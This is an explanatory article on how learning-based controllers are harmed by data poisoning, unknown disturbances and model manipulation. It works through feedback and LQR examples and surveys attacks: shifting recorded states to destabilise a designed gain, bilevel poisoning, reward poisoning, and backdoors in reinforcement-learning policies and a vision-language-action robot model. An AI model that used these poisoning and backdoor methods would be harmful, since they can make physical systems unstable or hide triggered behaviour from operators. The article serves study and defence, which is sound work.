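# Robustness of learning-based controllers to data poisoning, unknown disturbances and model manipulation

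## Controllers learned from data, and what it means for them to be stable

A controller measures a physical system and chooses the inputs that steer it, such as the torque at a robot's joint or the coolant flow in a reactor. Classical design starts from equations that describe the system. Learning-based control instead gets some or all of this knowledge from measurements on the real system or from runs in a simulator. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists applications including drone racing, walking robots, process control, power electronics and medication tapering.

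Relying on experience makes a controller vulnerable in three ways. Someone may alter the records before the designer uses them (data poisoning). The environment may affect the system in ways nobody modelled (unknown disturbances). Or someone may change the simulator, the learned model or the stored parameters the controller depends on (model manipulation). In each case the harm reaches the physical system through feedback, and a system with one variable is enough to show how feedback works.

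### Feedback around a single number

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant evolves; for a car on a straight road, position and speed would do. Take a plant whose state is one number x, say the deviation of a temperature from its target, and let k count time steps:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

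Here u is the input, the heating or cooling that the controller applies. With u = 0 the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 6 after ten steps and about 38 after twenty. Choosing the inputs in advance would not solve this, because any small error in the starting value would grow at the same rate.

Feedback means measuring the state and letting the input depend on it. The rule that turns measurements into inputs is the policy, and the simplest policy multiplies the state by a constant, the gain: u = Kx. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, which here obeys

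x(k+1) = (1.2 + K)x(k)

Deviations die out exactly when 1.2 + K has magnitude below one, so the gain K must lie between −2.2 and −0.2. A plant with several states and inputs has the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where A and B are matrices, and K is also a matrix. The closed loop is then stable, or more precisely Schur stable, if all eigenvalues of A + BK have magnitude below one.

A gain can fail by being too strong as well as too weak. With K = −2.5 the closed-loop factor is −1.3, so the deviation changes sign at each step and grows faster than it would without control. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) give the centrifugal governor as an early example of successful feedback. Its spinning balls swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and close the throttle, which holds the speed roughly constant under changing loads. Åström and Murray also warn that feedback can create oscillation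 and runaway behaviour.

### Choosing one gain among the stable ones

Stability leaves a whole interval of gains to choose from. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, picks the one that minimises a quadratic cost on states and inputs. With unit costs on the running example, the quantity to minimise is the sum of x(k)² + u(k)² over all future steps. The lowest achievable cost from a starting state x is Px², where P is the positive solution of the Riccati equation, which Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give in its general matrix form. For this plant it reads

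P = 1 + 1.44P − 1.44P²/(1 + P)

Multiplying out gives P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0, so P is about 1.95. The optimal gain is K = −1.2P/(1 + P), about −0.79, and the closed-loop factor is about 0.41. Other stabilizing gains give a higher cost. Starting from x = 1, K = −1.2 removes the deviation in one step but uses a large input, for a cost of 2.44. With K = −0.3, the deviation decays slowly and the cost is about 5.7.

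All of this used the numbers 1.2 and 1, the plant's A and B. A learning-based controller has to manage without them.

### From records to a gain

Suppose the designer has only a record of two transitions. From state 1, an input of 0 led to state 1.2, and from there an input of −1 led to 0.44. One option is to fit a model to this record and design the controller from it. The first transition gives A = 1.2, and the second then gives B = 1. For longer and noisier records, least squares replaces this arithmetic. The designer then computes the gain by solving the Riccati equation for the fitted model. Treating the fitted model as if it were the true plant is called certainty equivalence. Moderate accidental errors do little harm here. A fitted A of 1.1 would lead to a gain of about −0.70 and a true closed-loop factor of about 0.50, and the fitted value would have to fall to about 0.39 before the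 gain failed to stabilise the plant.

De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, showed how to compute a controller from data without first estimating a model, an approach called direct data-driven control. The closed loop under any gain is a weighted combination of the recorded transitions. To check K = −0.79, we need weights that combine the recorded states to 1 and the recorded inputs to −0.79. The weights 0.052 and 0.79 satisfy both conditions, since the states give 0.052 × 1 + 0.79 × 1.2 = 1 and the inputs give 0.79 × (−1) = −0.79. Applying the same weights to the successor states gives the closed-loop factor, 0.052 × 1.2 + 0.79 × 0.44 = 0.41, without using A or B. De Persis and Tesi then let a solver search over the weights, subject to a matrix inequality that guarantees stability, and compute the gain from the result. On a simulated, unstable batch reactor with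 four states and two inputs, data from fifteen time steps of random inputs were enough to compute a stabilising gain.

Both routes need records in which the inputs varied enough, a property called persistent excitation. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix whose columns are its successive stretches of length L has full row rank. For a noise-free plant with n states that the inputs can steer freely, order n + 1 guarantees that the recorded states and inputs, stacked in one matrix, also have full row rank, and so determine A and B. The scalar plant needs at least three inputs for this, such as 0, −1, 1, and a constant input is not enough. Records from routine operation under u = −0.5x do not determine A and B. Every transition multiplies the state by 0.7, which fits the true plant but also fits one with A = −0.3 and B = −2. On that other plant, the gain −0.79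 multiplies the state by 1.28 at each step, so the state diverges. The records still show that −0.5 is a stabilising gain, which is why Schoellig and colleagues can note that persistent excitation is not necessary for every data-driven design. For the LQR, *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (2026) gives full row rank of the data matrix as a necessary condition.

The difference between the direct and indirect routes depends partly on how they are formulated. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) describes a direct LQR method whose solution coincides with the certainty-equivalence one, so skipping the model need not change the controller. Skipping it does, however, remove what Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, describe as a natural point for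 engineers to validate the data and notice inconsistencies. Fitting a model has its own weakness when the plant is not really linear, because the new gain may drive the closed loop into a region that the data never covered, where the linear fit has no support (*Data-conforming data-driven control*, 2024).

### Learning a policy by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trying actions and scoring what follows. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions (the inputs), a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov property, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it, is that the state holds all the information required to infer its successor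 after an action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

and the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. The running example fits this mould with −(x² + u²) as the reward. Without a discount, maximising return is then the LQR problem with its sign reversed.

Policy iteration, the method that Pang and Jiang analyse, alternates between evaluating the current policy's cost and using that cost to improve the policy. With a starting gain of K = −0.5, the cost from x = 1 is 2.45. One round changes the gain to about −0.85 and lowers the cost to 1.96. The next changes the gain to −0.795, which matches the optimum to within rounding. The exact version requires A and B, while the learning version estimates the cost from recorded states and inputs. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the gain with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters to raise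 the return. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state and action.

A policy can maximize return and still be unstable. In the running example, an extreme discount of γ = 0.1 makes a gain of about −0.12 optimal. The closed-loop factor is then 1.08, so the temperature diverges, but the discount gives later errors almost no weight. Practical discounts are far closer to one, but a high return still does not prove stability. The comparison of methods by Schoellig and colleagues lists no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. Engineers can check the stability of a linear design from its eigenvalues, whereas the case for a neural policy usually rests on experiments.

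In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm collects its own data by acting on the plant or, more often in robotics, on a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset of earlier interactions, which suits plants where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. Its characteristic difficulty is distribution shift. The learned policy may lead to states and actions that are rare in the dataset, and the algorithm cannot try them out to correct a wrong estimate of their value.

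Some methods also learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can be used to generate extra training experience or to plan during operation. A planner searches over sequences of future actions, scores each by the states that the world model predicts, applies the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the search at the next step. Control engineers call this model predictive control. With a perfect model of the scalar plant, a planner that scores one predicted step acts like the gain −0.6. With two steps it acts like −0.76, and with three like −0.79, which is almost the LQR gain. Errors in the world model directly affect which action the planner chooses.

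### When something else pushes

Real plants do not follow their equations exactly. A disturbance w is an external input or modelling error that moves the plant and that the controller does not choose:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

If w never stops, the state will not settle at zero, and the definition of stability has to allow for that. Input-to-state stability is the property that bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations, which shrink as the disturbances shrink. In the discrete-time form that Schoellig and colleagues use, it requires

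|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + α(max |w|)

where β fades to zero as time passes, and α starts from zero and increases with the largest disturbance so far. For the LQR gain on the running example, the influence of the starting state shrinks by the factor 0.41 per step, and α multiplies the largest disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.41), about 1.7. Disturbances of at most 0.1 therefore leave the deviation at no more than about 0.17 in the long run. Under K = −0.3 the multiplier is 10 and the same disturbances could build up to a deviation of 1. Both loops are stable, and one of them is far more exposed.

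A stable linear loop is always input-to-state stable, but a stable nonlinear loop may not be. *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the example ẋ = −arctan(x) + w, where x is the state and w is a disturbance. When w is zero, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the restoring term never exceeds about 1.57 in magnitude, so a constant disturbance of 2 makes the state grow without bound. A test with little or no disturbance would not reveal this. That matters for neural policies, which make the closed loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

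For linear loops, engineers often measure exposure by the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies a sinusoidal input, over all frequencies ω. Write G for the closed loop's response from disturbance to state:

‖G‖∞ = max over ω of |G(e^{iω})|

With several states or disturbances, the largest singular value replaces the magnitude. In the running example, the LQR gain gives |G| = 1/|e^{iω} − 0.41|. A disturbance that alternates in sign at every step is multiplied by 0.71, and a constant one by about 1.7. The constant disturbance is the worst case, so the norm is about 1.7. The norm generally differs from the multiplier in the previous bound, but the two are equal here because the example has a single state. A designer can also choose the gain to make this norm small, instead of minimising the LQR cost.

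### Where the threats enter

Developing a working controller for a plant can involve several stages, though few controllers use them all. For example, a direct design computes a gain straight from plant records, and a policy trained purely in simulation may use no plant records beyond those used to build the simulator.

| Stage | What it contains | Threat that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, during data collection | The physical system and the experiment on it | Disturbances, which leave honest noise in the data |
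| Records | Stored states, inputs and rewards | Data poisoning |
| Simulator | Equations and parameters that stand in for the plant | Model manipulation |
| Learned model | Fitted matrices or a world model | Model manipulation |
| Policy | A gain matrix or network weights | Model manipulation |
| Operation | The closed loop at work | Disturbances |

Researchers make different assumptions about what an attacker can reach. Digge and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the state trajectory while the operator records, transmits or stores it, but never touches the plant, its sensors or its actuators. The operator then computes a gain that stabilises the plant described by the false records, and applies that gain to the real plant. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, assume that only part of the stored output data is in unprotected locations,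 so the designer can still trust some records. Poisoned records also corrupt anything the designer derives from them, so a learned model can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the model itself.

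## Stating what an attacker or the environment may change

No controller is robust to everything, so anyone building or judging one should first write down which changes it should withstand. Security engineers call the part about attackers a threat model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. A designer also needs a budget, which limits how much the attacker can change, and a model of the disturbances that arise without an attacker.

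### What an attacker can reach

Digge and colleagues let their attacker alter only the recorded states, because the operator chose the inputs and would more easily notice a change in them. Records for reinforcement learning also contain rewards. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists rewards, actions and transition dynamics as the common targets in that literature. Falsifying rewards alters the objective the policy is trained on, and falsifying next states alters the apparent effects of its actions.

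Some developers train a world model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on trajectories from a deployed robot. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, argue that the fine-tuning data are easier to reach than the original training process or the deployed parameters. An attacker might reach the data through the logging path, through a service that pools data, or as an insider with write access. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attacker is a company that sells recordings of people steering robots remotely. The recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe. The harm appears only if the customer trains a world model on them and uses that model to generate more training data.

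A simulator's developer can alter its dynamics but often has no access to rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that two common robotics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the reward.

An attacker may also target the finished controller. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) examines changes to the gain itself, and calls a gain extremely fragile if any change, however small, destabilises some plant consistent with the data. Suppose the records of the temperature plant allowed every A from 1 up to, but not including, 1.79, with B equal to 1. The gain −0.79 would stabilise all of these plants, but the slightest weakening of it would fail to stabilise those with A closest to 1.79.

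Papers need to state separately what they assume about live sensor readings. Shinohara and colleagues rely on protected storage for some of the records and assume that readings during operation are genuine. *State Backdoor* (2026) assumes that the attacker can disturb a robot arm's starting position when the arm is in use. An attacker generally needs access twice to use a backdoor, once to plant the behaviour and once to present the trigger.

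### What the attacker knows and wants

Digge and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither A nor B, nor how the operator computes the gain, only that the gain will suit the false records. In *State Backdoor*, the attacker has the training data but not the policy's architecture, parameters or training process, and uses a substitute model to prepare the poison. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues give the attacker the world model's architecture, its pretrained weights and the loss function used for fine-tuning. They also test an attacker who does not know the exact parameters or the later task. Shinohara and colleagues assume the most knowledgeable attacker, who knows the plant, its states, all the data and where the operator stores them.

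Attackers also differ in their goals. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) separates attackers who only want to lower the return from those who want to force a particular policy. Others want to make the loop unstable, which is a stricter goal. On the temperature plant, an attacker who makes the gain −0.3 instead of −0.79 almost triples the cost, but the loop remains stable. Digge and colleagues count an attack as effective only if every gain that would stabilise the plant described by the false records fails to stabilise the real plant.

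A backdoor combines two goals. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express them as quantities to be averaged over states s:

success: π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), which should be high

stealth: |V⁺(s) − V(s)|, which should be low

Here δ(s) is the state with the trigger added, a⁺ is the action the attacker wants, and π⁺ is the poisoned policy. V⁺ and V are the expected returns of the poisoned policy and a clean policy on the ordinary task. A policy that meets both goals performs normally in any test that omits the trigger.

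### During the interaction or afterwards

Online reinforcement learning has an inner loop, in which the policy acts and the environment responds, and an outer loop, in which the algorithm uses the collected experience to update the policy. At each step, an inner-loop attacker sees the current state, may add a trigger to it, sees the action that follows, and may then change the reward, all without knowing how the episode will end. An outer-loop attacker waits for the episode to finish, reads the whole trajectory, and decides which stored steps to alter.

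Rathbun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the outer-loop attack needs no more access than the inner-loop attack. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun and colleagues called outer-loop attacks more invasive because they often require malware that can read and write the training machine's memory. A malicious simulator works in the inner loop and doesn't need such malware.

For offline reinforcement learning, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction, between attacks during data collection and attacks after it. An attacker who interferes during collection can affect everything later in the episode. If the attacker changes the heating at the third step, every later temperature in the record is measured correctly but reflects the effects of that change. Liu and colleagues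 therefore count this kind of poisoning in whole trajectories. An attacker who edits the dataset after collection changes only the edited transitions, so they count those one by one. In both cases, a budget of r allows up to r additions, deletions or alterations.

### Why budgets do not convert into one another

A budget can limit the size of each change or the number of changes. The difference matters even for the two-transition record from which the designer fitted the temperature plant, with states 1, 1.2 and 0.44. If an attacker may shift each state by at most 0.1, no combination of shifts leads to an LQR gain that destabilises the real plant. If the attacker may change only one state, but by any amount, replacing 0.44 with 2.44 destabilises it. The fitted B becomes −1 instead of 1, the gain becomes +0.79, and the real deviation roughly doubles at every step.

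Larger datasets add the question of what to count. Liu and colleagues use a dataset for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2 million transitions in 2,000 trajectories of about 1,000 each. Four plausible budgets allow very different changes to it:

| Budget | Transitions open to change | Trajectories open to change | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry, by at most 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | At most 0.1 |
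| 0.05% of transitions | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | Unlimited |
| 20 trajectories | About 20,000 | 20 | Unlimited |
| One sensor's unprotected storage | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | Unlimited for that sensor, zero for the rest |

If a trajectory holds about 1,000 transitions, a guarantee against 1,000 altered transitions covers roughly one whole trajectory. A guarantee against 20 altered trajectories covers about 20,000 transitions, but it does not cover 21 altered transitions in 21 different trajectories. The number of transitions per trajectory also varies between datasets. In Liu and colleagues' Atari data, it is about 2,050 for Freeway and about 550 for Breakout.

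For the same guaranteed return, Liu and colleagues could tolerate a budget about ten times larger when they counted altered transitions instead of altered trajectories. But each trajectory contains 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory budget still covers about a hundred times as many altered transitions. They explain this gap by noting that an attacker who edits single transitions can pick the most damaging ones from the whole dataset.

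Other papers use other units, so their percentages cannot be compared without conversion. *SleeperNets* limits the share of state observations that the attacker alters, in both inner-loop and outer-loop attacks, and reports successful attacks at under 0.05%. Hu and colleagues limit the share of fine-tuning transitions that are poisoned. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* limits the share of time steps with a false reward and also bounds the rewards. Shinohara and colleagues use protected storage to limit which outputs the attacker can change. The attacker can change unprotected outputs by any amount and in any pattern but cannot change protected ones, and the operator knows which outputs are protected.

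### Disturbances without an attacker

Although the environment has no goal, a designer still has to decide how harmful to assume its disturbances are. The earlier limit of about 0.17 on the temperature deviation allowed for the worst sequence of disturbances up to 0.1. If the disturbances are random, independent and uniformly distributed over that range, the LQR gain keeps the root-mean-square deviation at about 0.06. A designer who assumes random noise will therefore promise tighter temperature control than one who assumes only the 0.1 bound.

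*On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems* (Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues, 2019) considers an adversary who corrupts parts of the training data at random, and derives probabilistic bounds on closed-loop stability. The bounds depend on the statistics of the corruption and the amount of data, and do not cover an adversary who chooses each false entry carefully.

Another option is to specify a set of possible plants. With B fixed at 1, the gain −0.79 stabilises every plant with A between −0.21 and 1.79. This description is closer to the worst-case disturbance than it looks. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) studies an adversary who picks the disturbance and pays a price of γ² times its squared size. The most harmful disturbance turns out to be proportional to the predicted next state, Ax + Bu, so it has the same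 effect as a change in A and B. That change stays below a chosen size ζ in each matrix if

γ² ≥ γ∞² (1 + max(‖A‖, ‖B‖)/ζ)

where γ∞ is the price below which the adversary could drive the cost up without limit. For the temperature plant, keeping the change within 0.1 requires γ² to be at least 13 times γ∞².

The plant may also change between training and use. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, lists this as model drift and gives altered production processes as one cause. If wear raised A from 1.2 to 1.85, the gain −0.79 would no longer stabilise the plant, even though the original data were accurate and nobody had tampered with anything.

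### How realistic the attackers are

There is little evidence from practice, and little of it concerns controllers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system. Only two described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Neither described a controller, and only 6.5% of respondents used reinforcement learning. Two further reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberately caused.

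These surveys and the attack papers report no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a controller in service. This is weak evidence of safety, since successful poisoning leaves few signs and operators may attribute the resulting failure to a fault. There may also be few learning-based controllers to attack so far. In CISA's examples of machine learning in industrial plants, most systems predict faults or advise operators, though some local controllers run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

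In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners who could access their data. Third parties had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data were public in 6.6%. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs during use, which a backdoor attack requires. But restricting access to training data does not guarantee that the data are clean. Among respondents whose training data were inaccessible to third parties, 10% had taken more than three quarters of the data from public sources, and 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models made by others.

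Grosse and colleagues also compared these answers with how much data researchers assume an attacker can alter. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources.

Some attacks on robots need only a few poisoned training episodes. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to place a Lego brick using a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With three poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones, the arm never succeeded when the instruction contained the trigger word, and succeeded about half the time when it did not. With one poisoned episode, success with the trigger was 6.7%. The poison did not cause all of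 that drop, because the trigger word alone cut the clean model's success to 27.8%. The test covered one task and one robot. Bühler and Schutera note that the community collection of LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, held about 22,900 episodes, so the same proportion of poisoned episodes would be roughly 230. Whether the attack would work at that scale is unknown.

Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It objects that some would not achieve anything a real attacker wants, and that academics carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that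 a real attacker has ever used a model's gradients to evade intrusion detection. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

Liu and colleagues argue that a motivated attacker can get around defences tested only in experiments, and that safety-critical uses therefore need worst-case certificates. Shinohara and colleagues concede that their all-knowing attacker is "unrealistic in practice", but a guarantee against that attacker also holds against any attacker who has the same access and knows less.

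The sceptics' case is strongest against elaborate attacks that depend on inside knowledge. It is weaker against the attack of Digge and colleagues, which requires no model of the plant, and that of Bühler and Schutera, which reuses existing recordings. A designer can also find out who has write access to the data far more easily than how skilled those people are. It is therefore reasonable to use the actual pipeline to set limits on what the attacker can change, and to assume the attacker has full knowledge within those limits.

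For a temperature controller learned from 2,000 trajectories, the written assumptions could be that one supplier's 20 trajectories may contain anything, and that this supplier knows the design method and wants to make the system unstable. They could also include that the live readings and stored gain are correct, that disturbances stay below 0.1, and that A may drift between 1.1 and 1.3.

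## How altered records lead to an unstable controller

A design method that works as intended can still produce a harmful gain, because it stabilises whatever plant the records describe. Digge and colleagues show how an attacker can alter the stored states so that every gain that stabilises the described plant fails to stabilise the real one.

### Shifting the apparent plant

The designer's record of the temperature plant contains two transitions, from 1 to 1.2 with input 0 and from 1.2 to 0.44 with input −1. Suppose the attacker adds d times the starting state to each successor, with d = −2. The successors become 1.2 − 2 × 1 = −0.8 and 0.44 − 2 × 1.2 = −1.96. A designer who fits a model to these transitions gets B = 1, which is correct, and A = −0.8, which is off by d.

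The same happens with any number of states. The false records fit the apparent plant

x(k+1) = (A + dI)x(k) + Bu(k)

where I is the identity matrix. The attacker does not need to know A or B, because the change only adds a multiple of one stored state to another.

The designer now solves the Riccati equation for A = −0.8, which reduces to P² − 0.64P − 1 = 0, so P is about 1.37 and the gain K is about 0.46. The closed-loop factor is −0.34 on the apparent plant, so the design looks sound, but it is 1.2 + 0.46 = 1.66 on the real plant. A deviation of 1 grows to about 160 in ten steps, compared with about 6 without a controller.

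A direct design, which computes the controller from the data without first fitting a model, has the same error. Its weights are chosen so that the weighted sum of the recorded starting states is 1. Each false successor equals the true one plus d times its starting state, so the computed closed-loop factor is again off by exactly d.

The first false transition ends at −0.8, but the second starts at 1.2. This gap does not matter if the records come from separate one-step experiments, or if the attacker edits data matrices that the designer has already assembled. For a continuous recording, Digge and colleagues give another construction that replaces the whole sequence with the one the apparent plant would have produced under the same inputs. Here that sequence is 1, −0.8, −0.36. The attacker can compute it from the original recording, so again needs no model.

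### Why every stabilising gain fails

Let K be any gain that stabilises the apparent plant, and let λ be an eigenvalue of the true closed loop A + BK, with eigenvector v. Then

(A + dI + BK)v = (λ + d)v

so each apparent eigenvalue is a true one shifted by d. The designer has made sure that |λ + d| is below one. By the triangle inequality,

|λ| ≥ |d| − |λ + d| > |d| − 1

If |d| is at least 2, every true eigenvalue has magnitude above one. One such eigenvalue would make the loop unstable, and because all of them are this large, every deviation grows. The argument does not depend on how the designer chose K, so it applies equally to an LQR gain and to one that makes the H-infinity norm small.

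Below 2 the guarantee disappears. Digge and colleagues prove that for any smaller shift, some gain stabilises both plants. One example puts all the true eigenvalues at −d/2, which puts the apparent ones at d/2, and both have magnitude below one. But the designer does not know d, and would find such a gain only by luck. For the temperature plant, the range of safe gains shrinks as follows:

| Shift d | Apparent A | Gains that stabilise both plants | LQR gain from false records | True closed-loop factor |
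|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 | −0.79 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.7 to −0.2 | −0.39 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 to −0.2 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 to −0.2 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| −2 | −0.8 | None | 0.46 | 1.66 |

The LQR design fails at a shift of about −0.81, well before the point where no safe gains remain. A shift of −0.5 leaves the loop stable but raises the cost from x = 1 by about 70%. For positive shifts, the design keeps the loop stable up to about 1.33. A designer who instead set the apparent factor to zero would get a true factor of −d, and would fail at a shift of 1 in either direction. The threshold of 2 is the shift needed to defeat all these designs at once. An attacker who knows which one the designer will use can succeed with a smaller shift.

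### The batch reactor and the size of the change

Digge and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on the batch reactor that De Persis and Tesi had used. The designer recorded 15 samples under random inputs between −1 and 1 and computed a gain with De Persis and Tesi's method. With d = −2, the solver found a gain that stabilised the apparent plant, but under that gain all four eigenvalues of the true plant lay outside the unit circle. Random noise of up to 0.05 in the recording did not change the result. Under heavier noise, the attacker could restore the effect by choosing a larger shift.

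The simulation covers one linear plant whose full state the designer can measure, and an attacker who can rewrite the entire state record. The changes are also large, since with d = −2 the attacker adds to each stored successor an amount twice the size of the preceding state. In the version that produces a continuous sequence, the errors accumulate. The reactor's fastest-decaying mode has an eigenvalue of about 0.42, which the shift turns into −1.58. Over 15 steps, a mode with that eigenvalue grows almost a thousandfold, while the reactor's own unstable mode, with eigenvalue 1.22, grows about twentyfold. Digge and colleagues' plot shows the poisoned trajectory leaving the true one after a few steps.

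They nevertheless describe the attack as difficult to detect, because the false sequence obeys a linear model perfectly. It would be hard to detect with an automated consistency test, but easier for an engineer who knows the plant. If a plant is stable without control, all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. A shift of 2 or more moves them all outside, so the altered records would show a stable process diverging.

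The temperature plant's false record does not grow, but it implies that the temperature deviation would change sign at every step with no input. Regular sampling of a continuous process with one state, ẋ = ax, always gives a positive A, equal to e^(aT) for a sampling interval T, so a fitted value of −0.8 should raise suspicion. A shift of +2 would avoid the negative sign, but the deviation would then appear to more than triple at each step.

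Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker could succeed with smaller changes by shifting only the directions in which the expected closed loop is nearest to instability. They leave this to future work, but earlier research had already shown how much smaller the changes can be when the attacker targets a particular design.

### Searching for the most damaging change

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, consider an attacker who does not know the plant but does know which loss the designer will minimise. The attacker chooses false inputs u′ and outputs y′ to

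maximise harm(K′)

where K′ minimises the designer's loss on u′ and y′, subject to

‖u′ − u‖ ≤ δᵤ and ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ δᵧ

This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The attacker must solve the designer's problem again to find the controller that each candidate change to the data would produce. The outer problem is generally non-convex, so Russo and Proutiere look only for local optima. When the designer's problem is smooth and convex, they can calculate how the controller responds to a small change in each record and use these derivatives to improve the attack step by step.

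Their main experiment attacks virtual reference feedback tuning, a method that fits a controller without a plant model. The designer specifies how the closed loop should respond, then computes the error signal that would have accompanied the recorded outputs if the loop had already responded that way. Least squares gives the controller whose response to this error signal best matches the recorded inputs.

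The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, and the controller had six parameters, tuned using 512 recorded samples. The attacker could change the inputs by up to 20% of their norm and the outputs by up to 5.7%. When the original experiment used random inputs, the attack made the closed loop unstable in 88.9% of 512 runs. White noise added to the inputs within the same 20% limit barely affected the controller's performance, so the damage depended on how the attacker arranged the changes. When the attacker changed only the outputs, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable.

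An operator who had kept a trusted copy of the input sequence could therefore have stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the copy would not help against Digge and colleagues' attack, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

Russo and Proutiere also bound how far the controller parameters θ can move:

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ c√n (‖y‖δᵤ + ‖u‖δᵧ)

where n is the number of parameters and c is small when the recorded signals are varied enough. This suggests that a richer experiment should make the attack harder. The simulations do not bear that out. With a plain pulse as the input, the share of unstable loops never exceeded 47.1%, and at the largest budget it was only 1.56%, against 88.9% for the richer random inputs. Part of the explanation may be that the attack maximised the designer's loss, which does not always rise with instability. A bound on the parameters also leaves open how close the original loop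 was to instability. Parameters are an unreliable measure of harm in the other direction as well: in a separate test, the attack moved them towards values three times the originals, and the closed loop's step response barely changed.

Russo and Proutiere then attacked De Persis and Tesi's optimal design on the same batch reactor. Very small changes to the inputs made the loop unstable, and the changes needed were smaller with 50 samples than with 15. In preliminary tests, altering the outputs with a budget of only 0.001 was also enough to destabilise the loop. Digge and colleagues' attack needs larger changes because it has to defeat every stabilising design and push every eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Since smaller changes can destabilise a particular design, a designer cannot treat the threshold of 2 as a safety margin. De Persis and Tesi's optimal design makes no allowance for errors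 in the records, and Russo and Proutiere call for a more robust version.

### Choosing the policy through false costs

An attacker may prefer a controller that works but serves the wrong purpose. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) show in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* that an attacker can achieve this by changing only the stored rewards, leaving every state and input intact. Their learner fits A and B to the transitions, fits a quadratic cost to the rewards, and computes the best policy for the fitted plant and cost. The attacker chooses a target policy and looks for the smallest change in the rewards that makes the learner adopt it.

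With finitely many states and actions, the attacker can make the learner adopt any target policy. In the simplest example, there are two states, and the reward is 1 for staying put and 0 for moving to the other state. Swapping the two rewards makes the learner move at every step. Ma and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on how much the attacker must change the rewards, both proportional to how much worse the target policy is than the best one. When the attacker measures changes by the Euclidean norm and the designer collects m records of every state and action, both bounds grow with √m, as does the norm of the honest rewards. More data of the same kind therefore does not require a larger change relative to the honest rewards, provided that the attacker can edit all of it.

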